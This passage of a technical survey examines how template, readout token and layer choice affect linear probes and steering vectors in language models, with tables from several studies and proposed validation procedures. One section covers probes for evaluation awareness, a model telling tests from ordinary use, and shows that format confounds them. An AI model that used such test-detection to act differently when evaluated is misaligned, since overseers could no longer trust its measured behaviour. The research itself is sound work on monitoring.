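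Most of these experiments vary the position within a fixed text, and only a few change the text around the answer:

| Experiment | Change to the text | Probe | Bearing on template dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues, readout positions | none | new for each position | only suggests an outcome |
| Orgad and colleagues, other datasets | task and prompt | fixed | can't separate the two changes |
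| Luo and colleagues, question removed | no question before the answer | fixed | tests a changed template |
| Luo and colleagues, key words replaced | what the question asks | fixed | tests a change of content |
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, every token scored | none | fixed | only suggests an outcome |
| Sadeghi and Becker, pooling | none | fixed for max, new for mean | only suggests an outcome |
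| Sadeghi and Becker, new text format | separator, or length and ending | new for each format | tests whether the label is still readable |

The last row comes from a control in which Sadeghi and Becker made the probe texts more like their steering prompts. For truth, they put a line break instead of a space between question and answer, and the AUROC of newly estimated directions changed by at most 0.002. For sentiment, they cut the review to 24 words and added "Overall, the experience was", which moved the last token from the review to the template. The AUROC fell by 0.014 to 0.025, but the shorter review alone may explain this drop. Sadeghi and Becker estimated new directions, as Haller and colleagues did, so even a large rotation might not show in the AUROC.

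When the researcher supplies the answer, the causal mask prevents text that a template adds afterwards from changing the activation at the answer token or the mean over the answer. The added text can still change the activation at the final token and the mean over the whole input.

Answers written by the model lack this protection because the whole prompt comes before them. Editing even the last line of the prompt can change both the vector at the answer token and the reply itself. If the edit adds "Answer in one sentence.", the model may write "Hartford." instead of a paragraph, which moves the last token next to the answer and shortens the span for an average. A drop in AUROC could then come from a change in the direction, the text or the share of correct answers. To separate these, a researcher can generate the replies once, feed the same replies back to the model under both prompts, and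 extract the direction again at the same answer tokens.

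## Steering vectors read before or after the answer is written

Probes for correctness worked best at the answer itself. But a steering vector has to change what the model writes next, so an activation that records what the model has already written may not help. Two studies compared steering vectors taken just before an answer with vectors taken after it. Braun and colleagues found little difference in how well they steer, whereas Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, found a large one.

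### Seven prompt types for the same behaviour

Braun and colleagues used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of questions with two possible answers, one of which matches a behaviour. They built the contrast pairs from an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, five worked examples that show it or its opposite, and an appended answer. They read activations at layer 13 throughout and took the mean difference over 250 questions.

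| Prompt type | What differs within a pair | Readout position |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | the answer | answer token |
| Instruction | the instruction | final token |
| Examples | the examples | final token |
| Instruction and examples | both | final token |
| Instruction and answer | both | answer token |
| Examples and answer | both | answer token |
| Instruction, examples and answer | all three | answer token |

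A prompt with none of the three ingredients is missing because its two versions would be identical, which makes the mean difference zero.

The vectors for one behaviour often point in quite different directions.

| Vectors compared | Cosine similarities |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| The three without an appended answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| The four with an appended answer | 0.25 to 0.86 |
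| The same four, leaving out the plain answer type | 0.61 to 0.86 |

Sampling noise can't explain the low values. With 200 or more questions, repeated samples under one prompt type gave vectors with cosines above 0.99.

The full range of 0.07 to 0.86 reflects changes in both template and readout position. No pair of vectors with the same readout position falls below 0.25, so the value of 0.07 must come from a pair with different positions. However, most pairs with different positions also differ in their instructions or examples.

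Some comparisons within the study separate the two, because the same three variations (instruction, examples, or both) occur at each position. The cosines between the vectors from these variations ranged from 0.32 to 0.44 at the final token and from 0.61 to 0.86 at the answer token, so the direction at the answer token depended less on the text before it.

The answer itself could account for the higher cosines at the answer token, so they don't show that this position gives a purer direction for the behaviour. Every pair read there also differs in its answer, in the same way under all three variations, and a shared component raises the cosines whatever it encodes. For example, if three vectors of length 1 have pairwise cosines of 0.38 and each gains the same perpendicular component of length 1, their cosines rise to (0.38 + 1)/2 = 0.69, which is within the range at the answer token.

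Each of the three variations without an answer also has a counterpart that differs only in including one. If the text up to the answer is identical, the causal mask makes comparing the pair equivalent to comparing two positions in the same prompt. Braun and colleagues don't analyse these pairs separately, but they suggest that vectors from the two positions differ because producing an answer requires different computations from producing the token after it.

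The instructions and examples describe or show the behaviour, so they are not padding. The cosines therefore measure how much the direction depends on how the prompt evokes the behaviour, and changing that alters the prompt more than rearranging neutral text does.

### Similar average effects from different vectors

To test steering, the researchers added each vector on 500 held-out questions per dataset and measured how much the model's score for the matching answer rose relative to its score for the other answer. All seven types had a positive average effect, and none was clearly better than the rest. Depending on the type, the relative score fell on between 29% and 43% of the questions.

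The behaviour being steered made a much larger difference than the prompt type. On the six easiest datasets to steer, the average effect was between 2.12 and 3.15 for every prompt type, and 9.5% to 22.5% of the questions moved the wrong way. On the six hardest, about half of the questions moved the wrong way, and some prompt types had a negative average effect.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer version of the study, reports that the effects of vectors from many prompt types correlated above 0.8 across datasets. It concludes that reliability depends more on how the model represents the behaviour than on the wording of the prompt. But correlations across individual questions were far more mixed, and the vector from examples alone correlated negatively with many others. Vectors from different prompt types therefore tend to steer the same behaviours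 but shift the answers to different questions, so they aren't interchangeable.

Nearly perpendicular vectors can have the same average effect if they share a component along the gradient of the answer scores. Two unit vectors that each have a cosine of 0.3 with that gradient and are otherwise perpendicular have a cosine of 0.09 with each other, but they change the scores equally. An evaluation based only on answer scores would not distinguish them.

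The test format also limits the comparison of positions. The researchers always tested on the plain multiple-choice questions, with no instruction or examples, and they acknowledge in the longer version that this may favour the vector from the plain answer type.

A template can make a vector look more reliable than it is. With the plain answer type, datasets were easier to steer when the activation differences of their contrast pairs pointed in similar directions. Prompts with an instruction and no appended answer gave the most consistent differences. With these prompts, a vector from 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from the full data, whereas the plain answer type needed about 100 pairs on most datasets. Yet the instruction vectors did not steer better. Every difference contains the same offset between the two instructions, so contrast pairs can agree because of the template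 as well as the concept.

### Before, after and in between

Ye and colleagues define the positions by what the model is about to write. Let $p$ be the text up to the point where the target behaviour would begin, and let $a$ be a continuation that shows it. The *execution-boundary state* is the activation at the last token of $p$:

$$b_\ell=h_{\ell,|p|}(p).$$

Once the first $k$ tokens of $a$ have shown the behaviour, the activation at the latest of them is a *post-realization trace state*:

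$$r_{\ell,k}=h_{\ell,|p|+k}(p\,a_1\dots a_k).$$

For example, if a reply starts with "During the week, I feel less stressed with my" and continues with "dog", the boundary state is at "my" and a trace state is at "dog".

The average activation over a whole reply often reflects a *mixed state*. In a reply full of emoji, most tokens come after some emoji and shortly before others, so the average captures both the emoji the model has already used and its preparation to use more.

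The distinction matters because an activation from which a probe can read a behaviour may not be able to reproduce it. In the phrase "my dog", a probe can surely tell from the activation at "dog" that the text mentions a dog. But the model uses that activation to predict the next word, which is rarely "dog". If a researcher adds it to an unrelated reply, the model may continue as though it had just mentioned a dog. The activation at "my" has to make "dog" likely as the next word, which is the effect steering needs.

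This argument makes a difference plausible but not certain. Models also use earlier words to stay on topic, so a record of a dog could make further mentions of it more likely.

### Steering success by source position

The experiments used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The 20 targets fell into four families: mentioning an everyday thing such as coffee (11 targets), adopting a tone or style (7), refusing to answer (1), and giving nonsensical answers (1). Each vector came from 16 prompts and was one of five kinds, including the mean difference and a plain average of the prompts with the target.

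The researchers added the vectors only while the model was writing replies to general questions such as "What supports creativity?" Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, counted a reply as successful if it showed the target and remained readable. For each source, the researchers tried several extraction layers, steering layers and strengths and kept the best result. The table averages over the kinds of vector and gives the four families equal weight.

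| Source text | Readout | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | final token | 33.6% | 50.6% | 58.6% | 47.6% |
| Prompt | span mean | 16.4% | 40.0% | 43.5% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | final token | 6.0% | 21.0% | 47.3% | 24.8% |
| Prompt and answer | span mean | 23.1% | 52.7% | 52.1% | 42.6% |
| Answer | final token | 7.8% | 24.1% | 33.0% | 21.6% |
| Answer | span mean | 11.9% | 19.3% | 28.1% | 19.8% |

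The first and third rows are nearly a matched comparison because an answer can't affect the vectors before it. If the chat markers match, the rows compare two positions in the same text. The position before the answer scored almost twice as high on average. Averaging over the prompt and answer recovered most of the loss, and in Qwen it did slightly better than the final token of the prompt.

Keeping only the best of many settings inflates all these percentages. When Ye and colleagues chose the settings on some questions and tested them on others, vectors read at the final token of the prompt still beat vectors averaged over the answer's tokens by 20 to 29 points, depending on the model.

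They then moved the boundary into the reply by supplying its opening words, as in the dog example. In front of this they put an instruction, three worked examples, or both. These are the averages over the three models:

| Text before the target | Final token | Span mean |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 48.3% | 39.7% |
| Examples | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Instruction and examples | 55.1% | 45.9% |

Reading the final token instead of averaging raised the score by about 9 points with an instruction and lowered it by about 4 without one. In the previous table, the boundary state with examples alone scored barely higher than the answer's span mean, even though it also comes just before the target. An explicit instruction therefore seems to matter at least as much as position. Ye and colleagues suggest that examples alone may not reliably create the intended boundary, but the theory becomes hard to refute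 if a position counts as a boundary only when it steers well.

The size of this gap depends on the judge. Gemma-3-27B was much more lenient, raising the success rate for Llama with the span mean of the answer from 12% to 59%. Under this judge, the boundary state with examples alone scored roughly 14 to 17 points higher than the span mean. That supports the theory better, although an instruction alone scored another 9 to 16 points higher.

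### Differences between the targets

Results differ greatly between kinds of target, which the overall averages don't show. Ye and colleagues give a breakdown for Gemma, shown here for the mean difference.

| Source text | Readout | Tone or style | Mentions | Nonsense | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | final token | 93.4% | 70.9% | 88.6% | 53.7% |
| Prompt and answer | final token | 69.0% | 84.7% | 97.1% | 3.7% |
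| Prompt and answer | span mean | 96.9% | 74.2% | 95.7% | 47.5% |
| Answer | final token | 78.9% | 31.4% | 25.7% | 62.5% |
| Answer | span mean | 67.0% | 18.5% | 1.4% | 42.5% |

Averaged over all four families, the final token before the answer scores 13 points higher than the final token after it. Refusal accounts for almost the whole gap, since without it the averages are 84.3% before the answer and 83.6% after. The refusal result fits the boundary theory, because a model that has finished refusing has no refusal left to prepare. But the position after the answer did better for mentions and nonsense, which we would not expect from the theory.

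These figures also reduce the conflict with the results of Braun and colleagues, who used mean differences too and found no clear best choice. The ranking depends on the target and on how researchers turn the activations into a vector. When the vector was a plain average of activations from the positive prompts, the final prompt token was the worst of the six sources in Gemma, at 20.6%.

### Tasks that end with the answer

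To avoid mixed states, Ye and colleagues also used 16 tasks in which the model maps one item to another, such as a word to its antonym or a country to its capital. The model finishes each task once it has written the answer, such as "small" for "big". On these tasks, steering with boundary states worked far better than steering with a span mean over text that included the answer, even when the prompt contained only examples.

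However, the comparison isn't well matched. The text with the answer was just "big" followed by "small", with no instruction or examples, and the readout averaged over all its tokens. Reading the answer token in the prompts that have instructions and examples would show how much of the difference comes from position.

A further experiment removed a boundary direction $u$ from the span-mean vectors $v$ of the main tasks:

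$$v'=v-\frac{v^\top u}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u.$$

Vectors from the prompt and answer worked less well after researchers removed their component along a direction that can also be found before the answer. Success fell from 52.7% to 33.4% in Qwen, from 52.1% to 30.5% in Gemma and from 23.1% to 14.9% in Llama, so about 60% of it remained. Some of what makes these vectors work therefore lies along that direction, but the drop doesn't show that the component represents a behaviour the model is about to produce. Removing any direction that steers well towards the target would probably weaken the vectors.

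### Location within a layer

Im and Li also tested which "location" is best for extraction, by which they mean a place inside a transformer layer. They compared the attention output, the sum of that output and the residual stream, the MLP output, and the residual stream at the end of the layer. They repeated the comparison at different layers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using mean differences. Steering improved up to about layer 13 and then declined, and the residual stream tended to work best.

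The readout token did not vary in this test, so the results can't show how reading before the answer differs from reading after it. The multiple-choice prompts end with the answer letter. For open-ended questions, a full response was appended and the activation was read at its last token, which is also after the answer.

### The output format in the boundary state

The activation just before the answer contains everything the model needs to produce its next word, including the format that the template requests. Ye and colleagues measured how much of this activation is unrelated to the target. They compared each prompt containing an instruction and examples with a *tail-only* prompt, which keeps only the last question and the opening words of the reply. The cosine similarity between the two final-token activations was 0.82 in Qwen, 0.77 in Gemma and 0.55 in Llama. Much of the activation is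 therefore the same with or without the instruction and examples that set up the target.

Their remedy, *tail subtraction*, is to subtract the tail-only activation from the full activation before averaging. The table compares this with the plain average and with subtracting the average activation for neutral prompts.

| Model | Plain average | Neutral prompts subtracted | Tail subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
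| Gemma | 28.8% | 60.1% | 86.3% |
| Llama | 16.8% | 34.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen | 40.6% | 58.4% | 72.5% |

The success of tail subtraction is somewhat surprising, because only one side of its contrast has an instruction and examples, so the template term stays in the vector. The neutral prompts have their own instructions and examples, so they should cancel more of that term. But their opening words differ, whereas tail subtraction uses exactly the same ending on both sides. With only 16 prompts, matching the last few words may matter more at this position than matching earlier text.

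Tail subtraction doesn't remove all effects of the output format. If the full and tail-only prompts both end with "Answer with a letter," the tendency to write some letter largely cancels. But if the target makes the model choose C, the preference for C appears only in the full prompt, so it remains in the vector. The same interaction between class and template made late directions follow their old option letters. Ye and colleagues asked for ordinary text both when extracting vectors for the behavioural targets and when testing them, so we can't tell from their high success rates what would happen if the format changed.

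Reading after the answer doesn't avoid the problem either, since the answer token may be an option letter. The mean over the prompt and answer is a reasonable compromise for tone and style, where it did as well as the boundary state in Gemma. But its value depends on how much of the span is answer and how much is template.

None of the three studies tests a steering vector on a reordered or padded version of one template. Braun and colleagues change the extraction prompt but always test in the same format, and Im and Li leave generalisation to new kinds of input for future work. Ye and colleagues test on questions without the instructions and examples used for extraction, so their vectors work outside the prompts they came from. But this change in prompt is the same for every source, and they don't compare the directions from different sources by cosine similarity. A position before the answer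 could therefore give the strongest steering in their experiments even if its direction changes a great deal when someone moves the options or rewrites the ending of the prompt.

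## Rules for choosing a layer and balancing templates

Switching layers, which researchers often try when a direction works badly, can't help if the template separates the two classes at every layer. This can easily happen in studies of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. The test prompts tend to come from benchmarks with a rigid layout and the ordinary prompts from chat logs, so a probe can separate them by layout alone. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied layout and purpose independently. A standard probe labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were in benchmark format. Other layers gave almost the same figure, but different training data cut it to 7.2%.

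### Ordinary requests in benchmark format

The data form four groups.

| Format | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | chat requests that a language model rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems |
| Free | opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark | first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chat logs |

Devbunova trained the standard probe on benchmark questions against original chat requests, with 1,076 prompts in each class and similar length distributions. She trained the paired probe on all four groups, so each purpose occurred in both formats, and held out a fifth of the prompts for testing. Both were logistic probes on the last prompt token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

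The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as tests in the two groups where format and purpose disagree. A perfect probe would label 0% of the rewritten requests and 100% of the free-format tests as tests.

| Layer | Standard, rewritten requests | Standard, free-format tests | Paired, rewritten requests | Paired, free-format tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94.3% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 98.6% |
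| 16 | 94.3% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 99.1% |
| 24 | 94.5% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 100.0% |
| 30 | 94.6% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 99.5% |
| 31 | 94.6% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 99.5% |

The standard probe is wrong about nearly every prompt here, and changing the layer makes a difference of at most 0.3 percentage points. Devbunova did not test layers below 8 or any other readout position, so results could differ at an earlier token.

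The standard probe's labels depend on the layout of a request rather than its tone. The probe labelled about 0% of requests as tests when they had a formal, academic tone but no benchmark layout. Small details of the layout also affect the labels. Some rewritten requests had an answer already filled in, and before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. The answers were presumably at the end of the prompt, close to the token that the probe reads.

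In the standard design the two classes have different templates, so a mean difference would include the whole effect of the format, as with a prefix in only one class. The paired design cancels that effect. Let $E$ and $D$ stand for tests and ordinary use (evaluation and deployment), and $B$ and $C$ for the benchmark and free formats. In the four-part split of the activations, the paired mean difference is

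$$\tfrac12\left[h(E,B)+h(E,C)\right]-\tfrac12\left[h(D,B)+h(D,C)\right]=\alpha_E-\alpha_D.$$

Logistic probes don't follow this equation exactly, but a probe that relied on format would do badly on the paired training data.

The drop from 94.5% to 7.2% overstates how well the paired probe isolates the concept. The standard probe was not trained on rewritten requests, whereas the paired probe was trained on prompts from all four groups and tested only on more prompts from those groups. Four group means in a 4,096-dimensional space will almost never lie in one plane, and when they don't, a linear probe can separate them under any labelling. The paired probe might therefore be detecting the four sources instead of what the tests have in common. A simple control would be to train a probe on a meaningless grouping, with benchmark questions and original chat requests in one class and the other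 two groups in the second. If it also scored near 100%, the paired probe's success would be weak evidence that it detects evaluation awareness.

The paired probe may not work beyond its training sources. Both probes labelled all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful test requests, as ordinary use. This isn't clearly an error, because the requests may contain no sign that they are tests, but it gives no evidence that the paired probe generalizes. Devbunova also acknowledges that she used one model and that some of the groups are approximations. For example, the opening line of a MuTual dialogue is a rather weak stand-in for a conversational test.

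Format also misleads models when researchers ask them directly. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used the same four groups in 32 model runs, and the best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on the four groups. They also trained a probe on questions about developer oversight, and it kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 when they reworded the questions. They take this as evidence of a signal that doesn't depend on format. But rewording a question doesn't put test content into chat format or chat content into test format, so this experiment can't rule out Devbunova's confound.

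### Three ways to rank layers

**Best validation score.** Researchers most commonly compute some score $S$ at every layer on held-out examples and take the best layer:

$$\ell^*=\arg\max_\ell S_{\text{val}}(\ell).$$

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built mean-difference probes from six datasets at all 80 layers of a model. For each of the six, it kept the probe with the highest AUROC on one selection dataset. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) describes a looser rule that keeps every layer where the vector reaches an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.7 on the data that produced it. That threshold can't detect a direction that works only on its training prompts.

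The score can also be a steering effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) defines $B(\alpha,\ell)$ as the average probability of the answer that matches a behaviour, after steering at layer $\ell$ with strength $\alpha$. The researchers first narrow the search to nine layers, then choose

$$\ell^*=\arg\max_\ell\left[\max_{\alpha>0}\big(B(\alpha,\ell)-B(0,\ell)\big)+\max_{\alpha<0}\big(B(0,\ell)-B(\alpha,\ell)\big)\right].$$

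This rewards a layer where the vector can move the answers both ways.

**Ratio of between-class to within-class variance.** This rule needs no trained probe. Poulis and colleagues give it as

$$R(\ell)=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_{\text{false}}-\mu\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(h\mid\text{true})+\mathrm{Var}(h\mid\text{false})},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean at layer $\ell$, and both the squared distances and the variances are averages over the dimensions. The ratio peaked at different layers for their nine truth tasks.

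Choosing steering layers by a similar measure worked no better than choosing them at random. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) tested *discriminability*, which compares the variance between classes with the total variance along the steering direction. They steered five models towards six personas and measured the probability of the matching answer. With one layer per task, the average probability across the five models was 76.5% for the layers with the highest discriminability, 76.6% for random layers and 75.3% without steering. A layer that separates the classes well is therefore not necessarily a good layer for steering.

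**Average pairwise cosine.** If $d_{\ell,i}$ is the activation difference for contrast pair $i$, this score measures how well the $N$ differences at a layer agree in direction:

$$A(\ell)=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(d_{\ell,i},d_{\ell,j}).$$

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, used the average cosine between pairs of activation differences to narrow the search for a steering layer. For each of 20 concepts, they combined five pairs of opposing instructions with 100 questions, which gave 500 differences per layer and 124,750 cosines to average. They read these differences at the final prompt token, but built the steering vectors from activations averaged over the response.

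### How well pairwise agreement predicts a useful layer

Robertson and colleagues searched for the best combination of layer and steering strength in two Gemma models and one Llama model. A judge model rated each reply for the concept and for coherence, and they defined utility as the average of the two ratings. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement reduced the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best utility from 13.7 to 8.2. The best utility hardly changed, but in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept the restriction noticeably hurt steering, by up to 10.8 points out of 100.

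The 15 layers included the best layer in 75% of cases. Fifteen random layers would include it about a third of the time, since the models have 27, 63 and 81 layers by the paper's count. However, useful steering layers tend to lie near the middle. In the best settings that Robertson and colleagues list, the middle 15 layers of each model include the best layer in 41 of 60 cases, or 68%. This comparison is rough because the listed settings include several ways of building the vector, but it suggests that much of the rule's success comes from avoiding both ends of the network. The rule may add more in large models. In Llama 3.3 70B, the middle 15 layers include the best layer in only 9 of 20 cases, and restricting the search by agreement saved more trials than in the other models.

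The ranking of layers also depends on the readout position. In 21 of the 60 cases, the correlation across layers between agreement at the final prompt token and agreement in the response averages was below 0.2. For a vector about the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma 2 2B, agreement at the final prompt token was highest in early layers, but steering worked best at layers 24 and 25. The restricted search missed those layers and lost 9.1 points. Searching the top 15 layers from both positions recovered them and raised the share of best layers captured across all cases from 75% to 83%. A researcher who moves the readout token should therefore choose the layer again.

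### How a format signal can raise every score

These rules measure how clearly or consistently two classes differ, but not whether they differ in the concept. In an invented example, the concept moves the activations by 1 unit at both layer X and layer Y. At layer X, the two classes have the same format. At layer Y, the format moves the activations by another 3 units in a perpendicular direction. Within each class, the activations vary independently along eight axes with a standard deviation of 0.5.

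| Measure | Layer X | Layer Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the original templates | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Variance ratio | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| Average pairwise cosine | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Cosine of the mean difference with the concept | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| AUROC when both classes have the same format | 0.92 | 0.67 |

All three rules would wrongly select layer Y. More examples wouldn't help, and neither would validation on held-out statements in the same two formats. The validation score also fails in this way with real truth directions, as shown by the early-layer probes that were near-perfect on plain statements but ranked negated statements backwards.

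Balancing can change the pairwise cosine in the opposite direction. Nguyen and colleagues read activations after appending "Yes" or "No" to each question, and each word matched the target persona in 350 of 700 pairs. They write the difference for a pair as $\pm t+b_i$, where $t$ comes from the answer word and $b_i$ from the behaviour. The $\pm t$ terms cancel in the mean difference but split the individual differences into two clusters.

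Suppose that every $b_i$ equals one vector $b$ of length 1, and that $t$ is perpendicular to it with length 2. With equal numbers of plus and minus signs, the mean difference is exactly $b$, but the average pairwise cosine is only about 0.2. If "Yes" always marked the behaviour, the cosine would be 1 and the mean difference would be $b+t$, which points mostly towards "Yes". A rule based on agreement would therefore give the worse design a perfect score. Similarly, Braun and colleagues found that prompts with an instruction gave the most consistent differences but did not steer better.

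This may also be why more agreement did not always mean better steering in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. One version of their rule scales every difference to length 1 and favours layers where the directions are spread out, whereas Robertson and colleagues look for nearly the opposite. In Qwen2.5-3B, this version raised the probability of the matching answer to 71.8% with one layer, compared with 64.3% for an existing rule that adds agreement to discriminability. The gains were much smaller or absent in the other models. The two studies also measured different outputs: Nguyen and colleagues scored Yes/No answers, while Robertson and colleagues scored open-ended replies. Neither result establishes how much the differences should agree in general.

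### Testing on templates that played no part in the choice

To test whether a direction depends on its template, the researcher needs a baseline for how much it varies when the template stays the same. Splitting the examples in half and extracting a direction from each half under the same template provides this baseline. If the directions from the two halves have a cosine of 0.75, and the directions from two templates also have a cosine of 0.75, there is no sign of template dependence.

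*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports such a comparison for evaluation awareness. The researchers placed the same tasks in text that framed them as either a test or ordinary use, and took the activation direction between the two framings.

| Readout | Same framings, different halves of the tasks | Different framings |
|---|---|---|
| Span mean | 0.9995 | 0.3749 |
| Last token | 0.9835 | 0.3520 |

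Sampling noise explains almost none of the gap, and changing the readout from a span mean to the last token barely affects it. A single task gave a direction with a cosine of 0.9925 to the one from the full set. Adding tasks under the same framing would therefore help very little, but adding framings could change the direction a lot. In this experiment, though, the framing conveys the concept, so part of the low cosine may come from the framings suggesting a test in different ways rather than from irrelevant wording.

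When sampling noise is larger, the researcher can correct for it. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the split-half cosines under templates A and B, and $c$ the cosine that the two directions would have without noise. If the noise in the two estimates is independent, the observed cosine is approximately

$$c_{\text{obs}}\approx c\sqrt{r_A r_B}.$$

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the same formula for correlations between noisy measurements. Comparing the first half of the statements under template A with the second half under template B keeps the noise independent. If both templates use the same statements, the two estimates share some noise and the formula overcorrects.

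A full test could go as follows:

1. Write several templates that change the text before the content, the text after it and the order of the options. Use every template for both classes.
2. Set aside at least one template, preferably one with a kind of change that the others lack.
3. At every combination of readout position and layer, extract a direction from each half of the statements under each remaining template.
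4. Compute the split-half cosines, the cross-template cosines and the AUROC of each direction on the other templates.
5. Choose the combination with the highest transfer AUROC, or the highest worst case if the direction has to work under every template.
6. Test that combination once on the template set aside, with new statements.

Here are invented results for four combinations. The split-half cosine is the same under both templates, so the corrected cosine is the cross-template cosine divided by the split-half cosine.

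| Readout | AUROC, same template | Split-half cosine | Cross-template cosine | Corrected cosine | Transfer AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final token, layer 24 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Final token, layer 16 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Content-end token, layer 16 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Content-end token, layer 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.59 |

Selecting by AUROC under the original template alone would favor the final token at layer 24, which transfers worst of the three usable combinations of token and layer. At layer 16, the two tokens have similar cross-template cosines (0.72 and 0.76) but fall short of 1 for different reasons. Nearly all of the shortfall at the content-end token is sampling noise, while at least half of it at the final token comes from the template. More data would therefore help at the content-end token but could raise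 the final token's cosine only to about 0.80.

The content-end token at layer 4 has the highest corrected cosine, but its direction barely separates the classes, so the choice should be based on transfer and not on the cosine alone. If the content-end token at layer 16 then reached an AUROC of 0.92 on the held-out template, the researcher should report that figure. The 0.93 is slightly too high because the researcher chose this combination of position and layer for that score.

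The final test should report the error rate at the old decision threshold as well as the AUROC. At layer 24, Devbunova's standard probe labelled 98.8% of benchmark questions and 94.5% of rewritten requests as tests. The threshold failed to separate the two groups, but the probe might still have scored most benchmark questions higher than the rewritten requests.

### What averaging, pairing and layer choice can remove

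| Method | What it can remove | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing formats | a format difference between the classes | effects of the format that differ between classes, and any other difference between the sources |
| Averaging over templates | effects that point in different directions under different templates | anything that all the templates have in common |
| Choosing a layer | nothing within a layer; it can only find one where the unwanted signal is weaker | a signal that is strong at every layer |

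Pairing needs only two formats if both occur equally often in each class. If both classes use the same single format, the direction could be specific to that format. This happened with option letters, whose effect Gao and colleagues largely averaged out with a mapping-balanced direction.

Averaging over templates can't remove a flaw that all the templates share. If every test prompt has answer options and no ordinary request does, averaging over ten versions of the options removes what is specific to each version but leaves the difference between having options and having none. Taking the direction from the same prompts at more layers, or at a token chosen by attention, would also leave this difference.

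Matching the two prompts in each pair more closely removes more of these differences at the start. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a probe from 16 pairs in which both prompts contain the same task, one framed as a test and the other as a request for help. The prompts are also similar in style, length and topic, so according to the paper the probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features. This matching rules out the crude layout difference in the standard data. But if most of the test versions contain the word "benchmark", the direction may still represent that word, and only test framings without it would reveal the problem.
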